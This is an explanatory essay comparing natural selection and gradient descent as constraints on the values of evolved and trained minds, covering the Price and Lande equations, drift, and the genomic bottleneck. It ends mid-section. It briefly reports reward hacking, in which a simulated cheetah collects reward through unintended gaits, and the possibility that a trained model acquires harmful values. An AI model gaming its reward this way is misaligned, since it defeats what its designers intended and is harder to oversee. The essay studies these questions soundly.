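# Natural selection and gradient descent as constraints on which minds arise

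## What it means for a process to constrain minds

Natural selection and gradient descent are the only processes that have so far produced systems that can reason, plan and hold a conversation. Natural selection changes living populations over many generations, and it produced human beings. Engineers use gradient descent to train neural networks, including the large language models behind today's AI assistants. Neither process could produce every possible mind, and each produces some kinds far more readily than others. A process constrains minds to the extent that it narrows the range in these ways.

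Suppose that intelligence able to build a technological civilisation evolved independently on a thousand planets, and that people on Earth trained a thousand AI systems of similar ability, each from scratch. Which thousand would have values more alike, and which would have values closer to human ones? These questions can have opposite answers, so evidence about one may not answer the other. A value here is something a mind pursues or avoids for its own sake, as distinct from what it knows or can do. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand honesty better than most people and still not value it.

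### Natural selection

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace discovered natural selection, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin later reduced it to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Offspring tend to resemble their parents in some of those differences (heredity). Individuals with certain traits leave more offspring than those without them (differential fitness). When all three conditions hold, the traits associated with more offspring usually become more common.

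Darwin's example was a population of wolves in which those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so raise more young. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of the wolves have long legs, that parents always pass on their leg length, and that long-legged wolves leave 10% more surviving pups on average. The long-legged share rises to 10.9% in the next generation and is more than half after 24 generations. Over far longer periods and across many traits, the same process can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye.

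Fitness, in the usual technical sense, is the expected number of offspring, or gene copies, that a variant contributes to the next generation. In his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives the example of an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten. Its fitness is five, though it will never have exactly five offspring. He also stresses that local, short-term advantage drives the whole process, without foresight.

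Lewontin's conditions do not always produce change. Godfrey-Smith describes a population of two large and two small individuals in which the large ones leave more offspring, but some of those offspring turn out small. The next generation again has two of each, because the pattern of inheritance cancelled the effect of selection. Similarly, selection can act on an animal's values only through their effect on reproduction, and even values that help reproduction will spread only if offspring inherit them.

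### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine what the network computes. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs. Training begins with the weights set to more or less arbitrary values. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and expresses the gap as a single number, the error. It then calculates how much the error would rise or fall if each weight increased by a tiny amount. The list of these figures is the gradient. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new examples.

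A network that multiplies its input by a single weight can show the arithmetic of gradient descent. If the weight is 3, an input of 2 gives 6. If the right answer is 10, the output is 4 too low and the squared error is 16. Raising the weight by 0.01 would lower that error by about 0.16, so the slope is −16. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. If the step is one hundredth of the slope, the weight rises to 3.16 and the error drops to about 13.5. Training a large language model involves the same calculation for billions or even trillions of weights at every step.

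Developers apply this procedure to language models in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in documents written mostly by people, such as books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction takes more than grammar. In their example story, David wants the same promotion as Linda, who has asked him for a reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what both of them want. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained specifically to be helpful.

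Post-training then adjusts the same weights so that the model answers as its developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes the main techniques. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, they may reward correctness directly. Some developers also use other AI systems' judgements.

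### What each process acts on

Described abstractly enough, the two processes look similar. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection in which the current set of weights is what evolves. New variants in gradient descent do not arise at random, since the gradient steers them, but this need not rule out the classification, because Lewontin's conditions do not require random variation either. The paper does not, however, call such cases natural selection.

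The similarity between the two processes tells us little about values, however, because they change different things. Selection changes which genomes are common in a population. A genome builds a brain, which then learns for a lifetime, but what it learns does not change the genome. Gradient descent directly changes the weights of the network that people go on to use, so almost no further growth or learning comes between what it adjusts and the resulting mind.

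Natural selection may not be the right counterpart to gradient descent. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong, the user CuriousApe11 argued that the right counterpart is learning within a single lifetime. Selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting state and its rules for learning. In AI, human engineers choose all of those, and gradient descent is the learning rule they have picked. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this is basically correct, but noted that another school, in which he puts Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives lifetime learning a much smaller role.

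How much of human values natural selection can explain is disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces even our sense of fairness or beauty partly to very old biological instincts, with learned associations, concepts and social norms added on top. If this is roughly correct, comparing selection alone with gradient descent alone would leave out much of what makes a human mind. A fairer comparison would set selection, the genome, brain development and a lifetime of learning against engineers' choices, pretraining and post-training. These two processes are not independent, since evolved minds chose the models' designs and wrote most of the training text.

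### Information, spread and distance

People who call a process "tight" may have any of three things in mind.

One constraint is how much information the process can write into a mind. According to *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), a label that assigns a picture to one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand categories. A reward carries only a few bits, while sound, images and video carry far more. Natural selection has to work through a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, which is far too small to list a brain's connections one by one (the "genomic bottleneck").

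Another measure is spread, which is how much the values of the resulting minds differ from one run of the process to the next. In this report, a tight process is one with a small spread. The capacity to write a lot of information into a mind makes many outcomes possible, but it does not determine whether separate runs will end in different ones. A printing press puts a book's worth of information on paper, and every copy comes out the same. A coin toss produces only one bit, yet two tosses disagree half the time.

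Any estimate of how much the resulting minds vary also depends on what counts as another run. Evolution could start over from the first cells, from something like a jellyfish, or from early primates, and a later start would probably produce less variety. A new training run could change only the random starting weights, or also the data, the architecture and the developer. Comparing evolution on a thousand planets with a thousand runs of one training recipe would unfairly make training look like the tighter constraint. Nate Soares, Ryan Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett disagree about which process confines values more tightly, but that question has no single answer until someone specifies where each run starts and what can change between runs.

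Similar performance is weak evidence of similar values. LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach very similar levels of error on a task, whatever their starting weights. But two networks that make equally few mistakes can still behave differently in situations the task never covered, where a difference in values would be most likely to show.

The last is distance from human values, meaning how far the typical product of a process lies from what humans value, regardless of the spread around it. AI developers at least have a target. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the character that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It also concedes that, because training is imperfect, "a given iteration of Claude could turn out to have harmful values". This could happen in two ways. Training might usually produce the intended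 character but occasionally miss, which is a matter of spread. Or it might reliably produce a slightly wrong character, which is a matter of distance, and repeating the same training would not fix it.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a single number expresses a mind's values, and humans are at 0. The values of evolved minds follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while those of trained minds follow one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Training constrains values much more tightly than evolution here. The question is what share of each group falls within 1 unit of humans, between −1 and 1.

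| Minds | Mean | Standard deviation | Share within 1 of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 2 | 3 | about 21% |
| Trained | 4 | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Trained, mean moved closer | 0.5 | 1 | about 62% |
| Trained, spread widened | 4 | 3 | about 11% |

About one in five evolved minds is close to us, compared with roughly one in a thousand trained minds. If the trained mean moves to 0.5 and the spread stays the same, the share of trained minds close to us rises to 62%. So the process with the smaller spread can produce minds that are nearer to us or farther from us than the other process does, and we can't tell which from the spread alone.

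In the last row, the mean stays at 4 but the spread of trained minds triples. This makes a close match about eighty times more likely, because a process with a narrow spread centered far from humans rarely produces a mind close to them. The wider spread also produces some minds that are much farther away. The average squared distance from humans, which equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, rises from 17 to 25. Whether the wider spread is an improvement depends on how much worse a very distant mind is than a moderately distant one.

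A single line cannot represent real values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes human valuation as many partly independent mechanisms that assess different aspects of a situation at once, so a mind could be close to us on honesty but far from us on the treatment of strangers. Humans also differ from one another and would be spread around 0. The distribution of evolved minds need not be a bell curve, either. They might fall into several clusters, in which case no actual mind would match the "typical" one.

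### What there is to observe

Humans are the only evolved species with advanced technology that anyone has observed. One case is not enough to establish how much evolved minds vary. Because that case is human, it also cannot be used to estimate how far the average evolved mind is from human values. Claims about evolved minds in general therefore rest on theory and on evidence from other animals.

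In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that evolution run twice from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results. They add that most evolved animals already lack the human kind of friendship and honesty. Lions, for instance, routinely kill the cubs of others so as to have more of their own. The animal evidence shows that selection can produce very un-human behaviour, even among mammals. It is less clear how far this evidence applies to species that build civilisations, which may need to cooperate in ways that lions do not. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how human friendship and honesty evolved.

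Trained minds are available in much larger numbers, and researchers can rerun the training of small ones at will. The large ones are a poor sample of independent runs, though, because their developers use overlapping text and similar designs. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call AI assistants "shockingly human-like" in their experience, while granting that the training is quite unlike either evolution or human learning. Their description concerns behaviour, and a model trained to predict human writing would sound human to some degree whatever it valued. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to predicting what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

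## How selection and gradient descent each take a step

Natural selection and gradient descent both build minds through very many small changes, and a short equation describes one such change in each process. Comparing the equations makes it easier to see which changes happen quickly, which happen slowly and which cannot happen.

### The Price equation

George Price was a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and at Bell Laboratories before he took up evolutionary theory in London. His equation gives the change in the average of any trait between a set of parents and their offspring. The biologist Andy Gardner explains it term by term (Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*):

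Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the trait, such as leg length, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness with the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the last term, the transmission term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E averages this over all parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring. This term covers mutation and any other systematic difference between parents and offspring.

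In the earlier wolf example, if long legs count as 1 and short legs as 0, the covariance is about 0.009, the rise from 10% to 10.9%. The transmission term is zero because pups always inherit their parents' leg length.

Transmission can also cancel selection. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, a population has two large and two small individuals. Each large one leaves three offspring and each small one leaves one, but a third of the large ones' offspring are small. Selection changes the proportion of large individuals by +0.25 and transmission changes it by −0.25, so it stays at one half.

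Price's equation follows from the definitions of fitness and of an average, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that both sides of the equation use numbers available only once the offspring exist, and that the covariance may be different in the next generation. Critics have compared the equation to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it makes no predictions but values it as a completely general definition of selection.

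Price also wrote the selection term as the variance of the trait times the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. If either factor is zero, selection doesn't change the trait's average, in line with Lewontin's conditions of variation and differential fitness.

### Several traits at once

Animals have many traits, and the same genes often affect several of them. For this case biologists use an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979:

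Δz̄ = Gβ

Watanabe (2023) defines the symbols in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*. Δz̄ is now a list of the changes in each trait's average. The selection gradient β lists how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. G is a square table with each trait's heritable variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits in the other entries. The covariances measure how strongly two traits tend to be inherited together.

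Lande's equation can make predictions only under simplifying conditions and while G and β stay roughly constant. The review *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* notes that β is the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the average trait. Evolution here resembles training, since β is a gradient in the same sense as the one used to train a network, except that selection moves a population up its gradient and training moves a network down its own.

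Suppose, as an invented example, that one trait is how much an animal cares for its own young and the other is how much it cares for unrelated young. Each has a heritable variance of 1. Mostly the same genes affect both, so the covariance is 0.9. Caring for its own young raises an animal's fitness, and caring for unrelated young lowers it by the same amount, so β is (1, −1). Lande's equation then gives:

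- change in care for own young: 1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1
- change in care for unrelated young: 0.9 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −0.1

Without the covariance, the changes would have been 1 and −1, so the shared genes have made the two kinds of care separate a tenth as fast. If the covariance were exactly 1, the two would not separate at all, because the population would have no heritable variation in the difference between them.

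The outcome depends heavily on the direction of the pull. The right-hand column shows plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, with two network weights in place of the two traits.

| Pull (β, or downhill slope of the error) | Population moves by | Two weights move by |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (1.9, 1.9) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) |

In the last row, caring for unrelated young has no effect on fitness, yet it rises almost as fast as the trait under selection. A value can therefore spread through a population as a by-product of selection on another trait, even if it has never helped anyone reproduce.

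Real populations show the same pattern. *Bicyclus* butterflies have a row of eyespots along the edges of their wings. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* reports that selecting on the size or colour of one eyespot changes all of them, even those on other wing surfaces. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, describes G as both scaling a population's response and deflecting it from the direction in which fitness would rise fastest.

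The human brain may be a by-product of this kind. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In his model, brains expand because their size is genetically correlated with the number of follicles that mature late in the ovary, not because of direct selection for brain size. According to *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, the expansion in this model depends on a challenging environment and cumulative culture, and neither cooperation nor competition produces it. This history is possible but not established, since the model recovers many patterns of human brain evolution but not all of them.

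Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, tested Lande's equation on behaviour. They raised three populations of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* with the same ancestors in increasingly salty conditions for 35 generations, then at a constant high salt level for 15 more. They measured body size and six rates at which the worms switched between staying still, crawling forward and crawling backward. About three quarters of the ancestors' heritable variation lay along a single combination of these traits, which only partly lined up with the direction of selection. The equation predicted the overall direction of change well, but individual traits did not always change in the direction selection favoured. After 50 generations, the three populations also differed somewhat in behaviour, despite having the same ancestors and environment.

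### The same pull on a network

The update in gradient descent is:

Δθ = −η∇L

θ is the list of weights, η is the step size, and ∇L is the list of slopes of the error L with respect to each weight. Nothing like G stands between the slope and the step. Selection can only change the proportions of variants that already exist, and where heritable variation is missing it has to wait for mutation to supply some. Gradient descent needs no variants, because the training program calculates a derivative for every weight. Some of those derivatives may be zero, but none is missing.

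The table above overstates how well gradient descent can adjust traits separately, because any tendency that we might call a value in a network depends on many weights, and each weight affects many tendencies. Suppose a network has tendencies A and B. We list the slopes of each with respect to all the weights, and scale A and B so that each list has length 1. If the lists overlap heavily, so that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.9, then a gradient step to raise A and lower B equally, with a learning rate of 1, changes A by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and B by −0.1.

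These are the same numbers as for the animals. Training can link two tendencies as tightly as inheritance can, and it can strengthen one that nobody rewarded. In a population the link comes from whichever genes happen to vary, while in a network it comes from the architecture and what the network has already learned.

### One form for both

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has shown that both updates are cases of a single form (Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*):

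Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

| Symbol | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| θ | average traits of the population | weights of the network |
| M, the metric | variances and covariances of the traits, as in Lande's G | step size, equal for all weights in the plain version |
| f, the force | slope of fitness against each trait | slope of performance against each weight, which is the slope of the error with its sign reversed |
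| b, the bias | differences between parents and offspring, such as mutation in a consistent direction | added terms such as weight decay and momentum |
| ξ, the noise | random drift | random choice of training examples |

Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero at each step, so weights that barely improve performance end up close to zero. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to the next one.

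Frank starts from the Price equation. He replaces the covariance of fitness and traits with a slope, f, times a variance, M, so the selection term becomes Mf. The transmission term becomes b, and he adds ξ for chance. He then shrinks the population's spread until its members are all at nearly the same point, where the slope of fitness across the population becomes an ordinary derivative. The population then has no variance left to supply M, so M has to come from somewhere else. Engineers choose it in training, while natural processes set it in a population. Strong selection tends to use up variation in the direction in which it acts, which slows further change until mutation restores the variation.

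This result supports only limited conclusions, because Frank describes his law as "not an empirical hypothesis" but a mathematical structure, a way of dividing any change into parts. The same form covers Bayesian updating and the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing system from a series of measurements, so having this form is not a reason to expect a process to produce a mind. A good fit to data does not confirm an equation of this type either. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* shows that one can write many Price-like equations for the same change, and that some have too few or too many terms to describe what is happening in the population.

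The law therefore gives no reason to expect evolved and trained minds to have similar values. The same training algorithm, with the same M, b and ξ, can produce a chess program or a chatbot, depending on the data that determine f. Also, θ is the finished network in training, but in evolution it is only what brains start from before they learn. Frank handles this case by calculating fitness after a lifetime of learning but passing on only the starting values.

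In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) similarly objects that Frank's law is "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning that it sorts the parts of an algorithm under headings but does not identify a population that would evolve that way. Grimmer instead starts with an imaginary population that reproduces asexually and mutates blindly, and follows one lineage within it, a cluster of similar individuals and their descendants. While the cluster stays narrow, its average genotype moves by its variance times the gradient of log fitness, so the variance acts as the step size. A lineage founded by one individual starts with no variance, so it cannot respond to selection in its first generation. Each round of mutation then adds variance, and the lineage moves faster.

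To keep the cluster narrow, Grimmer repeatedly picks part of it at random and follows only that part. This random choice adds noise, whose variance must equal the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus any growth in the variance of the cluster. With this kind of noise, ordinary stochastic gradient descent and several more elaborate training algorithms become faithful simulations of an evolving lineage. Adam, one of the most widely used algorithms, first needs a small change because its momentum keeps weights moving where the slope is zero, whereas a population under no selection can only drift.

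This link is closer than Frank's but holds under narrower conditions. Humans reproduce sexually, which breaks up combinations of genes that an asexual lineage would keep together. The clusters are also a modelling tool, and the modeller chooses their shape. Recovering the evolution of the whole population requires simulating many lineages and weighting each by its accumulated fitness, but a single training run corresponds to only one lineage.

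### Drift and batch noise

Random drift is change in a population through luck in who survives and reproduces. Its strength depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. Nₑ is usually smaller than the headcount. Mallard and colleagues kept their worms in populations of 10,000 but cite an effective size of about 1,000.

Selection has little influence over a gene variant whose effect on fitness is much smaller than about 1/Nₑ, because it has too little time to act. Chance alone will eventually eliminate a variant or spread it to the whole population, and for a common variant this takes on the order of Nₑ generations. A fitness advantage of s per generation adds up to about s × Nₑ over that period. If the total is far below 1, chance mostly determines the outcome.

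For an effective size of 10,000, the standard formula of population genetics gives these chances that a single new copy of a variant will eventually take over:

| Effect of one copy on fitness | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 20,000 |
| +0.001% | about 1 in 16,500 |
| −0.001% | about 1 in 24,600 |
| +0.1% | about 1 in 500 |
| −0.1% | practically zero |

A slightly harmful variant does nearly as well as a slightly helpful one. So if two versions of a value have almost the same effect on reproduction, chance can determine which one a species ends up with, and the result could differ between runs of evolution. But when thousands of genes affect a trait, selection can shift the trait's average even if each gene's effect is too small to outweigh random drift.

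Chance also enters training, because at each step the training program estimates the gradient from a batch, a random sample of the training examples. As Frank explains, the estimate equals the true gradient plus noise, and the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size. A batch four times as large therefore halves the typical error. Developers can choose the batch size. Some noise is useful because it can move a network out of a mediocre solution from which every small step would make performance worse.

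Batch noise does less lasting damage than drift. A variant that a population loses is gone until mutation recreates it, but a weight that an unlucky batch pushed the wrong way still has a derivative on the next batch. A steady slope also moves a weight in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors add up only in proportion to the square root of that number. If the slope is a fiftieth of the size of the noise, after 10,000 steps it will have moved the weight about twice as far as the noise. Training has no fixed threshold comparable to 1/Nₑ, although any run of finite length will miss slopes that are faint enough. Where the slope is exactly zero, the error doesn't correct the weights, and they may keep traces of their random initialization. To the extent that a model's values depend on such weights, two runs of the same training recipe could produce models with different values.

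### One outcome per life, one error per token

An animal's life affects selection only through the number of offspring it leaves. That number depends on disease, weather and luck as well as anything the animal wanted, and it isn't enough to identify which traits were responsible. A trait's contribution can be measured only across many individuals, as the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring in Price's equation.

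Pretraining gives far more frequent feedback than natural selection does. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training program calculates an error for each prediction, so a thousand-token article yields about a thousand errors. The program then works out how much each weight contributed to the total error. Some post-training is closer to natural selection. When developers reward only a correct final answer, the model may produce thousands of tokens and receive a single number. Gradient descent still adjusts all the weights, but the reward does not indicate which tokens helped.

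Such detailed feedback constrains a model's predictions very tightly, but it shapes the model's values only to the extent that those values affect its predictions.

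## How much information each process can write into a mind

Feedback can shape a mind only if something stores its effects. Natural selection stores them in a genome, and gradient descent stores them in a network's weights. The size of each is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

### The genome and the brain's wiring

DNA has four bases, so each position in a genome can hold at most two bits. The 3 billion bases of the human genome therefore hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Selection probably uses only a small part of this. According to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022), less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection, or about 110 megabytes at most. Even that part likely holds less than two bits per base, because different sequences can often do the same job. The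 rest of the genome may hold some information, spread so thinly that no single position shows signs of selection.

A brain's wiring takes far more space to write down. One method is to list the neuron that each synapse (a connection between two neurons) leads to. Identifying one neuron among N takes log₂(N) bits, so the whole list takes log₂(N) bits times the number of synapses. In the talk *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, Koulakov assumes that the human cortex has 10 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each. Each synapse then needs about 33 bits, and all 100 trillion need about 400 terabytes.

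Other published figures for the cortex are lower. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* gives 280 terabytes, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives 260. Neither shows the full calculation, but small changes in the inputs could explain the difference. Assuming 7,000 synapses per neuron instead of 10,000 gives about 290 terabytes, as does using a natural logarithm instead of log₂. Koulakov's method also uses bits to record the order in which a neuron's synapses are listed, although that order has no meaning. Leaving it out reduces his figure to about 270 terabytes. The disagreement matters little here, because on any of these figures the wiring is at least 300,000 times too big for the genome.

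These figures are for a wiring diagram with no patterns. Real brains have many patterns, so a shorter description may capture most of what matters. The arithmetic rules out only a genome that lists the connections one by one, and only in large brains. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which ones connect takes about 91,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

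### Zador's argument

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and argued that it may be useful to animals. He notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. By contrast, one image-recognition system of the time needed more than 10 million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would take about four months to collect that many.

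Zador concludes that much of what animals do is innate. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genome has to encode innate behaviour, but a mammal's genome has no room for a list of the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for making them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size.

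This limit could be an advantage because it helps prevent overfitting, in which a network with many adjustable numbers fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. A short set of wiring rules has no room for every accident of an ancestor's life, so the rules that survive are more likely to work in new situations. Zador adds that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, and takes this as a hint that the limit is "a feature rather than a bug". The hint is weak because selection has left no detectable mark on most of the human genome, so it isn't obvious that a shortage of space limits innate behaviour.

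Rules also leave room for variation. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a compressed description that development turns into an organism through a partly random process. Two animals with identical genomes would then have somewhat different brains even before they learned anything.

### A small network that builds a larger one

Zador, Koulakov and two colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks, in the paper by Shuvaev and colleagues. For recognising handwritten digits, the procedure was:

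1. Give each unit of a large network a ten-digit binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that help growing nerve fibres find their targets.
2. Train the large network briefly on the digits. In the first round it starts from random weights, and in each later round from the weights that step 4 put in place.
3. Train a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce those weights. It takes the labels of two units as input, and its output is the strength of the connection between them.
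4. Replace the large network's weights with the ones the genomic network generates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times, then test the large network with its generated weights, before any more training.

The large network had 636,010 weights and the genomic one had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. With generated weights alone, the large network got 94% of unseen digits right, compared with 98% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Shuffling the generated weights reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, so their arrangement mattered, not just their typical size.

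| Task | Compression | Correct before learning | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The method also worked on two video games, BeamRider and Space Invaders. In BeamRider, the compressed network played almost as well from the first episode as a fully trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

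Zador's argument also predicts that compressed wiring should help with new tasks, but Shuvaev and colleagues had mixed results. A network that started with weights generated for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. They suspected that both tasks were too simple to require any general knowledge of images. Weights generated for the photographs did help a network learn to read house numbers. They helped as much as copying the original network's weights, although the genomic networks contained 92 times fewer parameters.

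The benefit came from the early layers. When the researchers passed on only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, presumably because those layers were specific to the original ten categories. On the photographs themselves, a compressed network started ahead and then improved at the same rate as any other. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a small genome can provide useful innate skills. It gives less support to Zador's further suggestion that the genome's limits made us so smart.

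The result most relevant to values comes from a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward quickly with little force. With ordinary training, the cheetah often learned odd gaits, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. Shuvaev and colleagues call this reward hacking, which usually means collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend. Cheetahs that started from a genomic network ran normally. They also adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%, because the others first had to unlearn their odd gaits.

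*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) draws the general lesson that an error which survives the genomic bottleneck reflects the task or the environment, not an arbitrary quirk of training. If the same is true of values, a bottleneck would make them more similar across training runs by filtering out arbitrary differences. It would not necessarily bring them closer to human values, since every run would keep whatever its environment rewarded. The cheetah experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion because its network had only about 6,000 weights, the compression was only 4.9-fold, and it tested a gait rather than values.

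This experiment also differs from evolution in two large ways. The genome would have to compress the brain's wiring several hundred thousand-fold, far more than anything in the experiment. And gradient descent trained both networks, so what each generation learned passed directly into the genomic network, whereas genes don't record what an animal has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the overall effect is similar, because selection can favour animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly until the behaviour becomes innate (the Baldwin effect).

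### How fast selection adds information

Selection has to put information into the genome before the genome can hold it. Suppose that a fraction p of a population reproduces, all equally successfully, and that the rest leave no offspring. Relative fitness is then 1/p for the parents and 0 for everyone else. Hledík and colleagues measure the amount of selection in one generation as

C = Σ x w log₂(w)

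where x is the share of the population with a given genotype, w is the relative fitness of that genotype, and the sum runs over all genotypes. Only the parents contribute, so the sum comes to p × (1/p) × log₂(1/p), or log₂(1/p). If half the population reproduces, that is one bit. If one in a thousand does, it is about ten. The calculation assumes that genes alone decide who reproduces, and since luck plays a large part in real populations, the true figure is lower.

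Early work by Kimura and Worden treated this quantity as a limit on how much information selection could add per generation. At one bit per generation, selection would have added about 30 kilobytes, equivalent to 5,000 words of plain text, in the roughly 250,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That seems very little to account for all the differences between us and chimpanzees.

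*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* recounts the physicist David MacKay's finding that selection gains information faster with sexual recombination than with asexual reproduction. In an invented example, a genome has 10,000 positions, each with a better and a worse version that start out equally common. Individuals average 5,000 better versions, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half of the population reproduces, the parents average about 5,040.

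With sex, the offspring have the same average number of better versions as their parents, but shuffling creates new combinations, which restores most of the variation. The next round of selection can then raise the average by nearly another 40. In a very large population, the better versions would take over at all 10,000 positions in about 200 generations, an average of 50 bits per generation. Under the same selection, 1,000 asexual individuals would all descend from the single best one after about ten generations. That one would have about 5,160 better versions, and further progress would require new mutations.

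Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. Information can increase by at most kNC per generation, where N is the population size, C is the amount of selection in bits, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents. This is at least N times higher than the earlier limit, but populations can approach it only if selection on each position is weak. Much of strong selection only makes a variant spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result. If a variant takes over in a single generation because only its one carrier reproduces, each bit of information gained requires a full bit of selection. When selection only slightly improves a variant's chances, one bit of selection can add as many as N bits of information.

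For an effective population of 10,000 and a C of just 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changes in its direction may have reversed earlier gains. Adami (2011) stresses in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* that the information in a genome is about a particular environment. A population can lose that information when the environment changes.

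Selection also has to maintain the information it has accumulated, because mutation constantly erodes it. Older calculations put the limit at about 1/μ functional positions, where μ is the mutation rate per position. Weak selection on many positions can maintain more. In one simulation, a population of 40 individuals had 1,000 positions that affected a single trait. Each position held just 0.088 bits, because the better version was only moderately more common than the worse one. Together they held 88 bits, maintained by selection of about a thousandth of a bit per generation. Without recombination, the same amount of selection maintained less information.

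By their definition of information, if selection fixes the base at n positions and chance fills the others, the genome contains 2n bits from selection. A second population that evolved under identical conditions would match the first at those n positions and probably differ at most of the others. In this sense, the more information selection writes, the more alike separate runs will be. They also show that selection cannot specify a trait more precisely than it specifies the genome behind it. The same limit therefore applies to innate values, and chance has to settle the remaining details. This result does not establish how much those details matter for behaviour.

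### How much a trained network can store

Counting a network's weights is easier than measuring how much each one can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits each, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model could predict a particular sequence well only by storing it.

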